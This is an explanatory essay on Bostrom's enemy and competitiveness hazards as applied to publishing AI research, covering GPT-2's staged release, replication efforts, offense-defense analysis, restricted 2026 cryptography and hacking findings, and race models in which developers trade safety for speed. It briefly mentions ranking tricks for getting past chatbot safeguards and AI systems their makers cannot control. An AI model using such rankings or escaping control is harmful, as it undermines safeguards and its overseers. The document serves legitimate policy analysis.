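# Competitiveness and enemy hazards in the debate over publishing AI research

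## What Bostrom meant by enemy hazard and competitiveness hazard

Enemy hazard and competitiveness hazard are two ways true information can do harm by making somebody else stronger. The philosopher Nick Bostrom named them in a 2011 survey of the dangers of knowledge. He distinguished enemies, who may attack us, from competitors, who may outdo us without attacking. Both ideas recur in the debate over whether AI developers should publish results that a rival could copy or an attacker could use.

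Developers answer that question differently from case to case. In November 2026 Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, had AI-assisted results on lattice cryptography, a family of codes meant to withstand future quantum computers. The results included a new method of attack. Anthropic showed the work to outside cryptographers on 16 November and published it on 30 November. *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), by a panel called the Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), described the attack as far from practical against current US standards and welcomed research of this kind, provided it is disclosed responsibly.

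On 5 December Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that each had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet today. The companies told the US government, restricted access to the findings and withheld their methods. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that one fear among intelligence officials was that China could steal the work and use it to make progress on breaking encryption. That risk is an enemy hazard in Bostrom's sense.

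### The definitions

Bostrom (2011), in *Information Hazards*, defined an information hazard as a risk created when true information spreads, or might spread, and could either do harm itself or help somebody to do it. He deliberately excluded false information, although it can also do damage. For example, a company that exaggerates what its model can do does not create an information hazard under this definition, even if it frightens people or misleads investors.

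Bostrom catalogued ways knowledge can do harm, without estimating how common or serious the harms are or how they compare with the benefits of information. Calling a paper an information hazard therefore identifies a possible harm but doesn't settle whether to publish it. *What are information hazards?*, a 2020 explainer from Convergence Analysis, adds that "hazard" means a risk, so a paper on a plausibly dangerous technology can create a hazard even if the technology later turns out to be safe.

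Enemy hazard is the risk that an enemy or potential enemy obtains information that makes it stronger and so a greater threat to us. Bostrom's simplest example is a burglar who knows where we keep our money and when we will be home. His main example is military research. A country pays for new weapons and tactics. Its enemy watches the tactics in use, sends spies for the blueprints, or picks up the knowledge in some less definite way, and soon has the same capabilities. When fighting breaks out, "we battle our own inventions". The country created this hazard by producing knowledge worth stealing, even though it published nothing.

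An enemy hazard depends on which side gains more. Bostrom suggests that the United States might hold back from developing electromagnetic pulse weapons, which disable electronics, because it relies on electronics unusually heavily. Such weapons would help its adversaries more than the United States, even if American engineers built them first.

Competitiveness hazard (spelled "competiveness" in Bostrom's text) is the risk that a competitor becomes stronger by obtaining information, which weakens our position. It can arise without any ill will. Bostrom's example is a job applicant who loses the post to a rival who knew more.

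Bostrom's summary table lists enemy hazard as a subtype of competitiveness hazard, though his text introduces enemy hazard first, so a reader could easily take the two for separate categories of equal rank. The table's classification fits the definitions, since an enemy is a kind of competitor, one who may intend harm. The commercial special case is intellectual property hazard, in which a rival obtains a firm's intellectual property and weakens that firm's position. Rivals learn by watching how a firm makes and sells its products, taking those products apart, and hiring its staff. Firms respond with patents, non-disclosure agreements, locked doors and pay schemes that discourage people from leaving. Bostrom's wording is older than the current AI industry, and Bostrom (2009), *Information Hazards*, a draft of the same paper, already had the definitions in the same form.

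A single leak can be both a competitiveness hazard and an enemy hazard. If a Chinese developer obtained an American company's training methods, the leak would weaken the company's position against a competitor. An American official who regards China as a potential enemy would also see it as a threat to national security.

### Harm to whom

Both definitions refer to "us", so we have to specify whose position is at stake before applying either one. Bostrom gives the example of a criminal whom the police can arrest if they learn where he is. The arrest may be a good thing, and Bostrom holds that we should not classify the chance of a rightful harm as a risk. But he allows that there is an information hazard from the criminal's point of view, because someone may report his whereabouts.

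The same holds for companies. Suppose a laboratory publishes a method that halves the cost of training a model, and a rival adopts it, lowers its prices and takes some of the laboratory's customers. The laboratory has suffered the harm that defines a competitiveness hazard, but the customers pay less. Nothing in this example shows that society has lost by the publication, and it may well have gained.

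A public-interest argument against publishing therefore has to show that the firm's loss also harms other people. On intellectual property, Bostrom argues that whole sectors of the economy may suffer if firms cannot keep the benefits of their research. He lists that effect separately, among risks to markets, and notes that the law may already protect intellectual property too strongly in some areas. For AI, the usual argument is that closer competition makes developers less careful, which Bostrom discussed in a 2017 paper on openness. *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (2023), a paper on testing AI systems for dangerous abilities, raises a version of this worry, that developers who see their competitors' test results might behave less responsibly.

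Enemy hazard also depends on a point of view, though people notice this less. For officials who worry about theft by China, "us" means the United States and perhaps its allies. Someone in a third country might accept all their facts and still be unsure which side's advantage to fear.

### How the information travels

Bostrom classifies hazards a second time, by the form in which the information passes from one party to another. He lists six "modes" of transfer, and four of them bear directly on AI research. (The remaining two concern what an action reveals about the person who performs it, and the emotional force of a particular presentation.)

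A data hazard comes from specific data, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen or the blueprint of a thermonuclear weapon. In AI, the clearest counterpart is a model's weights, the numbers it learns during training. Anyone who has the weights and enough computing power can run the model without understanding how its makers trained it. *Model evaluation for extreme risks* counts trained models among the hazardous products of safety testing, since researchers may deliberately build a dangerous model to study it.

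An idea hazard needs no such detail. The idea of using fission to make a bomb may be all the guidance a well-prepared developer needs, and sometimes merely showing that something is possible encourages others to attempt it. The announcement by Anthropic and OpenAI carries this kind of hazard because, although it contains no methods, any capable reader now knows that the weaknesses exist and that researchers found them while testing AI models. Research papers can also give people ideas they would not have had themselves. Toby Shevlane and Allan Dafoe point out in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (2020) that a range of actors may be able to rebuild a model from a paper, while very few people outside the field could have had the paper's original insight.

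An attention hazard can arise even when the ideas or data are already public, because an adversary still has to search among many ways of doing harm for the ones that work. Suppose an AI company ranked twenty published tricks for getting past a chatbot's safeguards by how often each succeeds. The ranking would save an attacker a good deal of trial and error. It would save defenders the same effort, which is why companies might want to publish it.

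Bostrom also warns that clumsy suppression often backfires, because an adversary who notices that someone is hiding an idea may infer that it is valuable and invest more in pursuing it. *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’* (Johnson, 2026) describes a loosely similar episode in December 2026, when people online filled an information vacuum with increasingly dire speculation, including fears that banks and much of the internet would be vulnerable within days or weeks. Public rumour differs from an adversary's decision to invest, and false rumours fall outside Bostrom's definition. Still, the episode shows that withholding a method does little to prevent public speculation once the result is known.

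A template hazard involves information that nobody has written down as a set of facts. Bostrom introduces it with the processes and organisational structures that give one firm an edge and that a competitor might imitate. An AI example would be the way a laboratory divides its computing power between many small trial runs and one large training run. A rival could learn this by hiring a few of the laboratory's engineers, without obtaining any documents, so publication rules would do little to stop it.

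### The boundary with development hazard

Bostrom's third category for dangerous research is development hazard, in which progress in a field creates new capabilities that have bad consequences "independently of any particular extant competitive context". His leading example is physics before the Second World War, when basic research on particles and quanta helped make the atomic bomb possible.

If a technology threatens us because it would strengthen a particular enemy or rival relative to us, the risk is an enemy hazard or a competitiveness hazard. If the technology is likely to cause a severe accident, or lends itself to abuse by a wide range of individuals, groups or states, the risk is a development hazard. Bostrom calls the distinction "somewhat vague" and says that some technologies pose both sorts of risk. The unpublished cryptographic weaknesses seem to pose both, because a foreign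 intelligence service might exploit them against the United States, and so might any skilled thief.

By this test, much of what people say about AI misuse concerns development hazard, including OpenAI's fear in 2019 that many kinds of people might misuse its language model GPT-2. The danger of an AI system that its makers cannot control is also a development hazard, and Bostrom's examples of hazardous development include machine intelligence that surpasses biological intelligence.

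The type of hazard affects which remedies make sense. A country that fears one enemy can try to keep information from that enemy or stay ahead of it. Staying ahead doesn't protect against an accident with a technology the country is building, and it does little against abuse by thousands of scattered people who aren't competing with it.

### Leakage and the pace of research

The argument in Bostrom's 2011 paper most relevant to AI policy is about how fast a leader should go. He begins with the familiar case for speed, in which a country ahead in military technology may accept that its discoveries will eventually leak and plan to make new ones quickly enough to stay a few steps ahead.

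He then argues that this plan fails if the leader is already far superior, faces little serious threat, and has secrets that leak faster as its lead widens. For example, weapons may come in generations, and the leader may be unable to keep secrets more than about one generation ahead of the enemy. Introducing new generations faster will then bring both countries to more destructive weapons sooner without widening the lead. Bostrom's example is the fission bomb. A power already supreme in conventional weapons might harm itself by inventing the bomb long before its enemies could have.

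A small example with invented numbers shows the mechanism. The leader starts at generation 5 and the follower at generation 4. Through its own research the follower advances one generation every four years. It can also copy everything the leader has except the newest generation. After eight years the positions are these:

| Leader's policy | Leader | Follower | Lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop research | 5 | 6 | −1 |
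| One generation every four years | 7 | 6 | 1 |
| One generation a year | 13 | 12 | 1 |

Under the fast policy, the leader has to make four times as many advances to end up with the same lead, and the follower ends up six generations more advanced than it would have been otherwise. If the leader stops altogether, it loses its lead. The best policy in this example is to match the follower's own pace.

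Bostrom adds that the technology may have a ceiling, after which it is difficult or impossible to improve further. If the ceiling in the example is generation 13, the fast leader reaches it in year 8. The follower can copy up to generation 12 but needs four more years of its own research for the last step, so it catches up in year 12. Under the slow policy, it doesn't catch up until year 36. Bostrom therefore concludes that a leader who wants to stay ahead for as long as possible may wish to advance at the slowest pace that keeps an acceptable lead at every point until the technology matures.

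This argument depends on the rule for leakage, which Bostrom offers only as a possibility. Suppose instead that each secret lasts three years, regardless of the size of the lead. If the follower's own research is slow, a leader who advances one generation a year will then be about three generations ahead, while one who advances every four years will never be more than one ahead, so moving faster would extend the lead. Whether leakage in AI depends on the size of the lead or the age of the secret is an empirical question. The argument also assumes a large lead, and a company a few months ahead of its nearest rival does not have the slack that Bostrom's superpower has.

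Because the hazard begins with discovery, the argument supports restraint in research as well as in publication. The US government seems to have reasoned this way in 2026. VandeHei reports that the Trump administration asked the AI companies to pause their work on mathematics that might break encryption, though it is unclear whether all of them did.

The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser opposes that kind of restraint. Goldwasser (2026), in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*, supports caution in disclosing discoveries that threaten systems in use, but distinguishes this from slowing discovery, and doubts that a few laboratories or one country can contain mathematics. This challenges the premise of Bostrom's fission example, that the enemy would have taken much longer alone. If adversaries are about to find the same weaknesses, a pause wastes time that defenders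 could have used. Goldwasser co-founded a company that sells encryption products, and the AI companies that cite the article have their own reasons to want to continue. The disagreement depends on how close the adversaries are, and neither interest is evidence of that.

### Two responses

Bostrom ends the paper by sketching two contrasting attitudes rather than proposing a policy. He says it is not trivial to tell which attitude has more to recommend it.

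One response is restraint. Universities and learned bodies would give up their unquestioning commitment to the pursuit of truth and consider which areas of knowledge to promote, which to leave alone and which perhaps to impede. Scholars tend to think their own field deserves support, so outsiders would take part in the decision, and democratic processes might have more influence over the direction of research. Restraint need not involve censorship, because a society can instead invest less in finding out certain things.

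The other attitude is a firm commitment to openness. Its supporters can accept that true information sometimes does harm, but still believe that free inquiry has brought great benefits and that attempts to curtail it are dangerous. Restrictions on information have often served special interests. Bostrom also cites the physicist Arthur Kantrowitz, who argued that openness is better than secrecy even for military strength. Bostrom thinks perhaps the strongest reason for an uncompromising stance is itself an information hazard. Norms of truth-seeking and truthful reporting are fragile, and each convenient exception may weaken them.

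Bostrom writes that the best response to an information hazard is often "no response", which means carrying on as though the hazard did not exist. He suggests that the benefits of information may exceed its costs by so much that, even after fully accounting for the hazards, we still put too little into discovering and sharing it.

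## GPT-2's staged release and the argument from misuse

AI researchers have long shared their code and trained models routinely. In 2018 OpenAI, then a little-known laboratory in San Francisco, was the only prominent developer publicly arguing for less sharing, according to Shevlane's doctoral dissertation, *The Artefacts of Intelligence*. The dissertation draws on 42 interviews with AI researchers.

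Some OpenAI staff had helped to write a 2018 report, *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*, with academics largely from Oxford and Cambridge. As Shevlane recounts, the group warned that open publication gives malicious actors more powerful tools, and that researchers often reproduce new algorithms within days or weeks. They asked whether security might sometimes justify delaying or withholding a finding, but left the question open and expected that limiting the spread of AI research would be difficult. Soon afterwards, OpenAI predicted in its new Charter that "safety and security concerns will reduce our traditional publishing in the future".

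### The four releases

OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model trained to predict the next word in 40 gigabytes of internet text, on 14 February 2019. Given a few opening lines, it could continue for a page or more. It produced reasonable text about half the time on familiar subjects such as Brexit, but it could do badly on technical ones. It also sometimes described fires burning under water.

OpenAI wrote in *Better language models and their implications* (2019) that it feared people would use large language models "to generate deceptive, biased, or abusive language at scale". Its examples included misleading news articles, impersonation, spam and phishing. It therefore published a research paper, the smallest version of the model, and code for generating text, but withheld the larger versions, the training data and the training code. OpenAI quoted the prediction in its Charter that it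 would publish less, and described the decision as an experiment that might prove mistaken.

At first OpenAI promised only to discuss its strategy again in six months. It began to speak of a "staged release" in May. The table gives the size of each model in parameters, the adjustable numbers that make up its weights. (OpenAI originally gave the three smaller sizes as 117, 345 and 762 million.)

| 2019 | Model | Released at the same time |
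|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million | Research paper and code for generating text |
| May | 355 million | Sample text from all four sizes; a simple detector |
| August | 774 million | A report on social impacts; a template agreement for sharing models with partners |
| November | 1.5 billion | A stronger detector; an updated report |

OpenAI withheld GPT-2 partly for fear of misuse, but a senior member told Shevlane that doing so was also "a symbolic thing". Staff expected much more capable models within a few years and wanted publishing habits to change before then. They had also noticed a Google blog post that listed long, realistic articles among the uses of a similar system, and they wanted to frame the debate before others released such models. Because withholding GPT-2 was partly practice for later models, the fact that it did little visible harm doesn't settle whether the decision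 was a good one.

### What OpenAI found

In *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models*, Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues (2019) sorted possible misusers into three tiers, from lowest to highest: people with little skill, people who could build something like a spam tool, and well-resourced groups such as state-sponsored hackers. OpenAI monitored online forums with a history of spreading disinformation. It found discussion of misuse but no direct misuse, and the discussion had declined by mid-May. The people involved showed little technical understanding.

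The apparent lack of misuse is reassuring only about the lower two tiers. OpenAI acknowledged that it could not easily observe governments or sophisticated criminals, and it knew that several governments had experimented with GPT-2 and other language models. The largest model was also unavailable for most of this period, so the apparent lack of misuse could mean that the danger was small or that withholding the model worked.

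Researchers at Cornell University asked people to rate the credibility of text from three of the models. The 355-million version scored 6.07 out of 10, the 774-million version 6.72 and the full model 6.91. In November OpenAI cited the small increase between the last two as a reason for releasing the full model. That reason does not support the August release of the 774-million version, which brought most of the gain. At the time of that release, OpenAI said that earlier research on credibility, including Cornell's, had made it more cautious about releasing language models.

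The Middlebury Institute's centre on terrorism fine-tuned GPT-2 on white supremacist, Marxist, jihadist and anarchist writing, and the model produced propaganda consistent with each ideology. This showed that extremists could adapt the model, but not that they wanted to or that they would gain much over writing their own propaganda.

OpenAI's best detector recognised text from the full model about 95% of the time. The company considered this too low to rely on alone, and had estimated in August that a working system would need an accuracy of 99.9% or more. If machines wrote 10,000 of a million posts, a detector that judged 95% of both human and machine text correctly would catch 9,500 of the machine-written posts but also flag 49,500 posts by people. More than four in five of its alarms would be false. At 99.9% accuracy, it would catch 9,990 and wrongly flag 990.

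### Bostrom's categories applied to GPT-2

OpenAI's announcement did not use Bostrom's terms, and none of the 82 references in its November report is to his work. Shevlane and Dafoe's 2020 paper on the case cites *Information Hazards* once, on unintended harms. Still, Bostrom's categories help show what OpenAI was worried about.

The stated worry, abuse by many kinds of people, is mainly a development hazard. To treat it as an enemy hazard, one would have to name an adversary, show that it could not easily build such a model itself, and explain why cheap synthetic text would help it more than it helped us. A foreign government that used fake news to disrupt an election would count as an enemy, and some people had urged OpenAI not to release the model before the American midterm elections of November 2018. But a government is also the kind of actor best able to train its own model, and Solaiman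 and colleagues concluded that staged release would mainly affect actors of low and middling ability.

OpenAI published GPT-2's method but held back the weights of the larger models. Bostrom would call the method an idea hazard: any competent reader could learn from the paper that enlarging a known type of model and training it on more text produced this new fluency. The withheld weights, which were the finished product, are a data hazard.

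The publicity also created an attention hazard. Solaiman and colleagues believed that press coverage of the first release had prompted the talk of misuse on the forums. That interest faded before anyone was known to have acted on it. The secrecy also spurred researchers to replace what had been withheld. Two students at Brown University built a public substitute for the missing training data. In 2023 the substitute was still getting close to 500,000 downloads a month, according to Brown University's *Four years later, AI language dataset created by Brown graduate students* (2023).

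Holding back weights also requires keeping them secure. When Stability AI tried a staged release of its image generator Stable Diffusion in 2022, the weights leaked 12 days after the company first offered hosted access, as *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) records.

### The critics

Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, two master's students at Brown who had never worked on language models, set out to show that withholding GPT-2 was futile. In August 2019, three months before OpenAI released its largest GPT-2 model, they published one of the same size with similar scores on most tests. In *OpenGPT-2*, they and their colleagues valued the computing at about $50,000 and argued that an overwhelming number of interested parties could replicate GPT-2.

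Connor Leahy, an undergraduate in Munich, had built a copy of GPT-2 earlier. In *Replicating GPT2–1.5B*, Leahy estimated having spent 200 hours and €600 to €800 on the project, and promised to release the model on 1 July unless somebody offered a convincing reason not to. After discussions with other researchers, Leahy kept it private. The copy was also weaker than hoped. In an *Addendum*, Leahy judged that releasing it would have had less effect than releasing the original, though it might have given someone a shortcut to a better model.

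These cases show that capable amateurs could come close to GPT-2 within about six months. They are weaker evidence that an ordinary spammer could have done so, because Google gave both projects free computing and the Brown students adapted code that another research group had published.

That group, at the University of Washington, had built a fake news generator called Grover. Rowan Zellers, a member of the group, defended its release in The Gradient's *Why We Released Grover*. Zellers thought the danger was small for the time being, because propagandists need text that stays on message and Grover still required a lot of human direction. The largest version cost only $35,000 to train, so a serious adversary could build something bigger. Defenders needed the weights because the best generator was also the best detector. Grover distinguished its own articles from human ones with 92% to 97%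 accuracy.

Richard Socher, chief scientist at the software company Salesforce, first criticised OpenAI by arguing that such models were not dangerous. Later, when releasing a Salesforce model called CTRL, he accepted that they posed dangers but argued that this strengthened the case for openness, since researchers need access to a tool to guard against it.

OpenAI's own results cast some doubt on whether defenders needed the weights. Its most accurate detector, which outperformed those built from GPT-2, used a different kind of model that doesn't generate text. Training it did require examples of GPT-2's writing, but OpenAI had published samples from all four model sizes in May. The Middlebury researchers also found that Grover became much worse at spotting GPT-2's text once they had trained GPT-2 on extremist material. But without the weights, outsiders could not run that kind of test on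 the largest model unless OpenAI accepted them as partners, and it had accepted four.

Both sides borrowed from computer security. OpenAI called its policy "responsible disclosure", the practice of telling a software maker about a flaw before telling the public. Gokaslan pointed out that the delay for software flaws is often only about a month. Zellers compared Grover to the models of possible attacks that security researchers build to prepare defences.

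### Shevlane and Dafoe's reply

In *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, Shevlane and Dafoe argue that AI researchers applied conclusions from computer security to their own field without checking that they held there. Publishing a software flaw often helps defenders because somebody can write a patch within weeks, the patch removes the flaw completely, and computers install it automatically. AI misuse more often exploits social habits. Criminals had recently used synthetic speech to imitate a chief executive on the telephone. The fraud worked because people recognise each other by voice, a habit that is useful and very hard to replace. Telling the public to distrust what it reads can also do harm, since people may come to distrust true reports.

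The paper offers a way to estimate whether a publication will increase or reduce misuse. The estimate depends on whether attackers would have obtained the knowledge anyway (counterfactual possession) and whether they can understand and apply it. The same factors matter for defenders, along with how many people will work on a defence, whether an effective one exists, and how hard it would be to spread.

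The attackers who gain most from a publication are therefore those who can use the knowledge but could not discover it themselves. Shevlane and Dafoe call this range of ability the "Goldilocks zone". Suppose, for illustration, that without publication 0% of amateurs, 10% of professional spammers and 90% of state agencies could run a fake-news operation, and that with it 5%, 60% and 95% could. Publication then adds 5 percentage points among the amateurs, 50 among the spammers and 5 among the agencies.

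Who benefits most from a release depends on what is released. A scientific insight matters most to skilled groups that narrowly missed it, while code helps less skilled people and weights help those who cannot afford training. By this account, OpenAI's policy was better targeted than its critics acknowledged, because it withheld the parts most useful to people in the middle of the range of skill and resources. We can learn least about these people from how easily a government, or a student with free computing, could replicate the model.

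Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that publishing AI research will increase misuse in a significant fraction of cases. They leave out the other benefits of open science, so a paper could fail their test and still be worth publishing. They also offer no measurements, and the number of people in the zone for GPT-2 remains unknown.

### "Someone else will publish it"

More contentiously, Shevlane and Dafoe count the chance that attackers will discover something themselves, but exclude the chance that another research group will publish it. They say researchers should instead ask "what decision would I want rolled out across the whole field?" They also reject the excuse that a paper adds only a small step to what others have done.

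The GPT-2 case supports the argument against judging small steps in isolation. Some critics had argued that GPT-2's text was too hard to control to be useful for propaganda. Within months, Grover and CTRL let users specify details such as a headline or a style, so a judgement about GPT-2 alone would soon have been out of date.

The case also shows how arguments for publishing can become circular, with each group truthfully pointing to others' openness while adding to it. Zellers defended releasing Grover partly by arguing that replication was easy, and the Brown students then used Grover's code to show that replicating GPT-2 was easy. Their work would have taken longer if the whole field had withheld its code.

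But a single researcher cannot decide for the whole field. In May, OpenAI considered how likely others were to publish and when, and it is hard to see how it could otherwise have predicted the effect of its own release. Several groups did limit what they released. AI21 Labs and the conversational AI company Hugging Face both held back larger models, the Grover team at first shared its largest model only with researchers who applied, and Leahy published nothing at full size. In August OpenAI could still say that nobody had publicly released a model as large as its biggest, although it had spoken to more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2. The Brown students then released a model of that size.

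The more groups that can release a model, the less likely it is that all of them will hold back. If each group independently has a 90% chance of holding back, the chance that all do is 59% with five groups and 12% with twenty. Shevlane notes that one large machine-learning conference in 2020 accepted over 1,000 papers from nearly 500 organisations, and that universities have little power to stop their researchers from publishing.

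Asking what the whole field should do therefore makes sense for those who can influence it, such as conference organisers or a few leading laboratories that talk to each other. But it is a poor guide to what one group will achieve by not publishing. Anyone who ignores the likelihood that others will publish will overestimate the harm prevented, and may give up real benefits for a few weeks' delay.

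### Claude Mythos Preview

Jack Clark, who helped write the GPT-2 announcement, recalled five years later in *Import AI 375* (Clark, 2024) the "very confident claims" that OpenAI had made based on the model. *GPT-2 five years later* (Willison, 2024) quotes his view that well-founded forecasts of AI risk tend to come true eventually, but that forecasters have a poor record of predicting when, at what scale and how severely.

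In April 2026 Anthropic, where Clark now works, restricted access to a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, because of what it described as a leap in hacking ability. It gave selected organisations access through a programme called Project Glasswing so that they could secure their own software. OpenAI, by contrast, had first released weaker versions of GPT-2 to the public. People now use "staged release" loosely enough to cover both approaches, and the blog post *Staged release* criticises the term for becoming vaguer since GPT-2.

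The evidence of danger was much more direct for Mythos Preview than for GPT-2. The GPT-2 evidence consisted of sample texts, surveys of credibility and the Middlebury experiment, none of which measured whether the model made a real disinformation campaign cheaper or more effective. With Mythos Preview, testers could measure the harmful skill itself. Epoch AI (2026), in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?*, reviewed the public evidence and found a real jump in the ability to exploit software flaws, about seven months ahead of the trend, but found the practical gain in discovering flaws unclear. In April Mythos Preview also became the first model to defeat the UK AI Security Institute's small, weakly defended test network.

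The analogy with software disclosure also fits this case better than it fit GPT-2, because the weaknesses are in software and the people who received the model early could repair them. Soon afterwards, on 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, for general use, with safeguards that sent some requests to a weaker model.

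## How publishing can tighten a race between AI developers

OpenAI withheld GPT-2 because some users might misuse it. A competitiveness hazard could endanger everyone even if no reader meant any harm, by bringing rival developers so close together that none could be careful without falling behind. Bostrom worked through this argument in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), when, as far as he knew, no academic work had addressed it directly.

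### Bostrom's argument

Bostrom uses "openness" to mean releasing source code promptly and publishing freely about algorithms and ideas. He is concerned with the final stages of a race to build superintelligent AI. If all developers have the same algorithms and code, they differ mainly in computing power and data. More developers can then build systems close to the state of the art, and the leader's margin shrinks.

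A developer with a small lead cannot stop without risking that lead. This matters most if part of the control mechanism (whatever keeps the AI doing what its designers intend) depends on the details of the finished system, because developers could then install or test that part only after everything else worked.

A developer with a narrow lead also can't easily accept a safe system that performs worse. Bostrom imagines a safe AI that runs a hundred times slower than an unsafe one. A developer well ahead of the others could use the slow version for a while as it looked for better controls or reached an agreement that kept anyone from launching the unsafe kind. A developer barely ahead would lose its lead by doing the same.

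Bostrom gives the example of a developer that must pause for six months to design, build and test a control solution once the rest of its AI works. Suppose the leader is nine months ahead of a rival that will skip this work. The leader can pause and still finish three months ahead. If shared code has cut the lead to four months, the rival finishes two months earlier than the leader. The leader would stay ahead if the rival also paused for six months, but Bostrom expects a large enough pool of competitors to include at least one team willing to proceed without adequate safeguards.

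Publishing changes the outcome here only because the control work takes six months, which is longer than the four-month lead but shorter than the nine-month one. It would make no difference if the work took two months, which fits within either lead, or three years, which exceeds both.

Bostrom also considers whether openness would speed up AI development overall and leave less time to prepare. He gives this less weight because he doubts that a little more openness would change the pace much.

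### What openness offers in return

Openness makes it less likely that one developer becomes powerful enough to keep the benefits of advanced AI for itself. Elon Musk gave this as a reason for co-founding OpenAI.

But openness could also help a small group to win, if the last obstacle is an idea rather than computing power. Bostrom sketches a simple model in which researchers find key ideas at random. Say a lone researcher has a 10% chance of finding any given idea in the time available, and a group of ten has a 65% chance. If an AI requires three ideas and nobody shares, the lone researcher has a 0.1% chance of finding all three and the group has about a 28% chance. If everyone publishes and only one idea is still missing, the chances are 10% and 65%. The group is still more likely to succeed, but by a much smaller factor.

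Some people hope that AIs from many developers would keep each other in check. Bostrom is doubtful, partly because developers who share code will build similar systems, which may all have the same flaw.

Bostrom gives more weight to the argument that outsiders could help with safety. Secrecy keeps outsiders from improving an AI's abilities as well as its safety, so the argument favours openness only if safety gains more from their help. He thinks it might, because developers get plenty of objective feedback on whether their AI works but less on whether it is safe, and so can more easily fool themselves about safety. An exceptionally conscientious laboratory might be better off without outsiders, but he observes that most groups will probably think this describes them.

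Openness does little harm while advanced AI is far off, because whatever a laboratory publishes would have spread anyway by the final stage. A laboratory might therefore publish now and stop later. But one of the main reasons for openness was to promise that everyone would share in the benefits, and that promise is not credible if the laboratory can stop publishing whenever it likes. OpenAI had openness "explicitly built into its brand identity", in Bostrom's words, but in its 2018 Charter it predicted that it would publish less.

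The defence of early openness also holds only for a limited time. In *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies wrote that the leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research. If those companies are right, the defence no longer applies to much of what they might publish today.

Bostrom's advice depends on the kind of information. He calls openness about safety techniques unambiguously good, provided it does not reveal too much else. He generally welcomes openness about goals and governance, because competitors who expect to benefit from a rival's success have less reason to cut corners. But he has doubts about openness in science and source code, especially in the late stages. He is divided on whether developers should reveal how capable their systems are. Revealing this would help society prepare, but it made the race more dangerous in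 a model he had published with two colleagues.

### The race model

That model comes from *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), in which *n* teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability *x*, a random number between 0 and µ, and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Its score is *x* − *s*, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI succeeds with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

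A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. When *e* is 1, a team thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. The number µ measures how widely capabilities vary between teams. When µ is large, capability mostly decides the race, and a team gains little by skimping on safety.

Each team chooses the safety level that serves it best, given what the others do. The result depends on what the teams know:

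- If no team knows any capability, even its own, each chooses *s* = µ/(*en*).
- If each team knows only its own capability, it chooses *s* = *x*/(*en* − *e* + 1).
- If every team knows every capability, the top team chooses *s* = Δ/*e*, where Δ is its lead in capability over the second team.

Whenever a formula gives more than 1, the team chooses complete safety.

If two teams with *e* = 1 and µ = 2 know nothing about either team's capability, both choose *s* = 2/2 = 1, and there is no disaster. If each knows only its own capability, a team with *x* = 1.2 chooses *s* = 0.6, which means a 40% chance of disaster if it wins. Averaged over all possible winners, the risk is 1/3. If capabilities are public and the rival's is 1.0, the same team leads by only 0.2, so it chooses *s* = 0.2 and runs an 80% risk. Against a rival at 0.1, it would run no risk. The average risk when capabilities are public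 is 5/12, or about 42%.

When teams keep their capabilities private, only weak teams take risks, and a weak team wins only if all the others are weak too. Once capabilities are public, even a very strong team takes risks if its nearest rival is close. Armstrong and colleagues call this an information hazard, since the teams would be better off not knowing each other's capabilities.

The same formulas give the risk of disaster in other cases:

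| Case | No team knows any capability | Each knows its own | Every team knows all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, µ = 2, *e* = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Two teams, µ = 1, *e* = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Five teams, µ = 2, *e* = 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| Two teams, µ = 1, *e* = 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |

In the last case, where enmity is lower and capabilities vary less, public knowledge is safer than private knowledge. So even within this model, knowing more does not always increase the danger.

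The model does not include the publication of algorithms or code. But if publishing makes developers' capabilities more alike, as Bostrom argues, µ falls, and if it lets more developers compete, *n* rises. Halving µ or going from two teams to five raises the risk much more than making private capabilities public. So the model supports the worry about shared code at least as strongly as the worry about shared test results, though its percentages don't forecast any real race.

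### Knowing where rivals stand

In that model the team with the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, added luck, so that a team leading by *d* points wins with probability 1/(1 + exp(−*md*)), where *m* is the "decisiveness" of the race. A team with a lead of 0.1 wins 52% of the time if *m* is 1, 65% if *m* is 6, and 99% if *m* is 50.

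Learning about a rival can then lead teams to compete less if they are far apart, or to cut corners if they are close. Emery-Xu and colleagues find that public information is more dangerous than private information only when decisiveness is high. In the example they plot, the ranking reverses at *m* = 6. They expect decisiveness to be low when nobody knows which approach will work, and high when a new technology is an iteration of an existing one. If so, revealing capabilities becomes more dangerous as AI matures, much as Bostrom thought publishing code would.

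Their historical cases include one of each kind. After the Soviet Union launched Sputnik in October 1957, the United States could see that it was slightly behind, and it hurried its own satellite into orbit by January. In the missile race, the Soviet Union hid its real strength and boasted of a large arsenal. American planners believed they were far behind and built quickly. By 1961 the United States had 40 intercontinental missiles and the Soviet Union had four. These cases illustrate the model but don't test it very well. The Sputnik case shows haste more than a decline in safety, and because the Soviet Union boasted as well as hid its strength, it is hard to know what secrecy alone would have done.

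The 2023 paper on evaluating AI models for extreme risks draws on this work to warn about sharing test results. Results shared before a release might alert competitors to a coming product and lead them to rush out their own. A developer might also learn that it is falling behind and sacrifice safety to catch up. In the model of Emery-Xu and colleagues, this second risk applies mainly to a developer close behind the leader, since one far behind has little to gain by sacrificing safety. The 2023 paper suggests that developers tell each other promptly about alignment problems, where a model behaves in ways its makers did not intend, but describe its training only in outline. They would report dangerous capabilities only above thresholds set high enough to hide the details.

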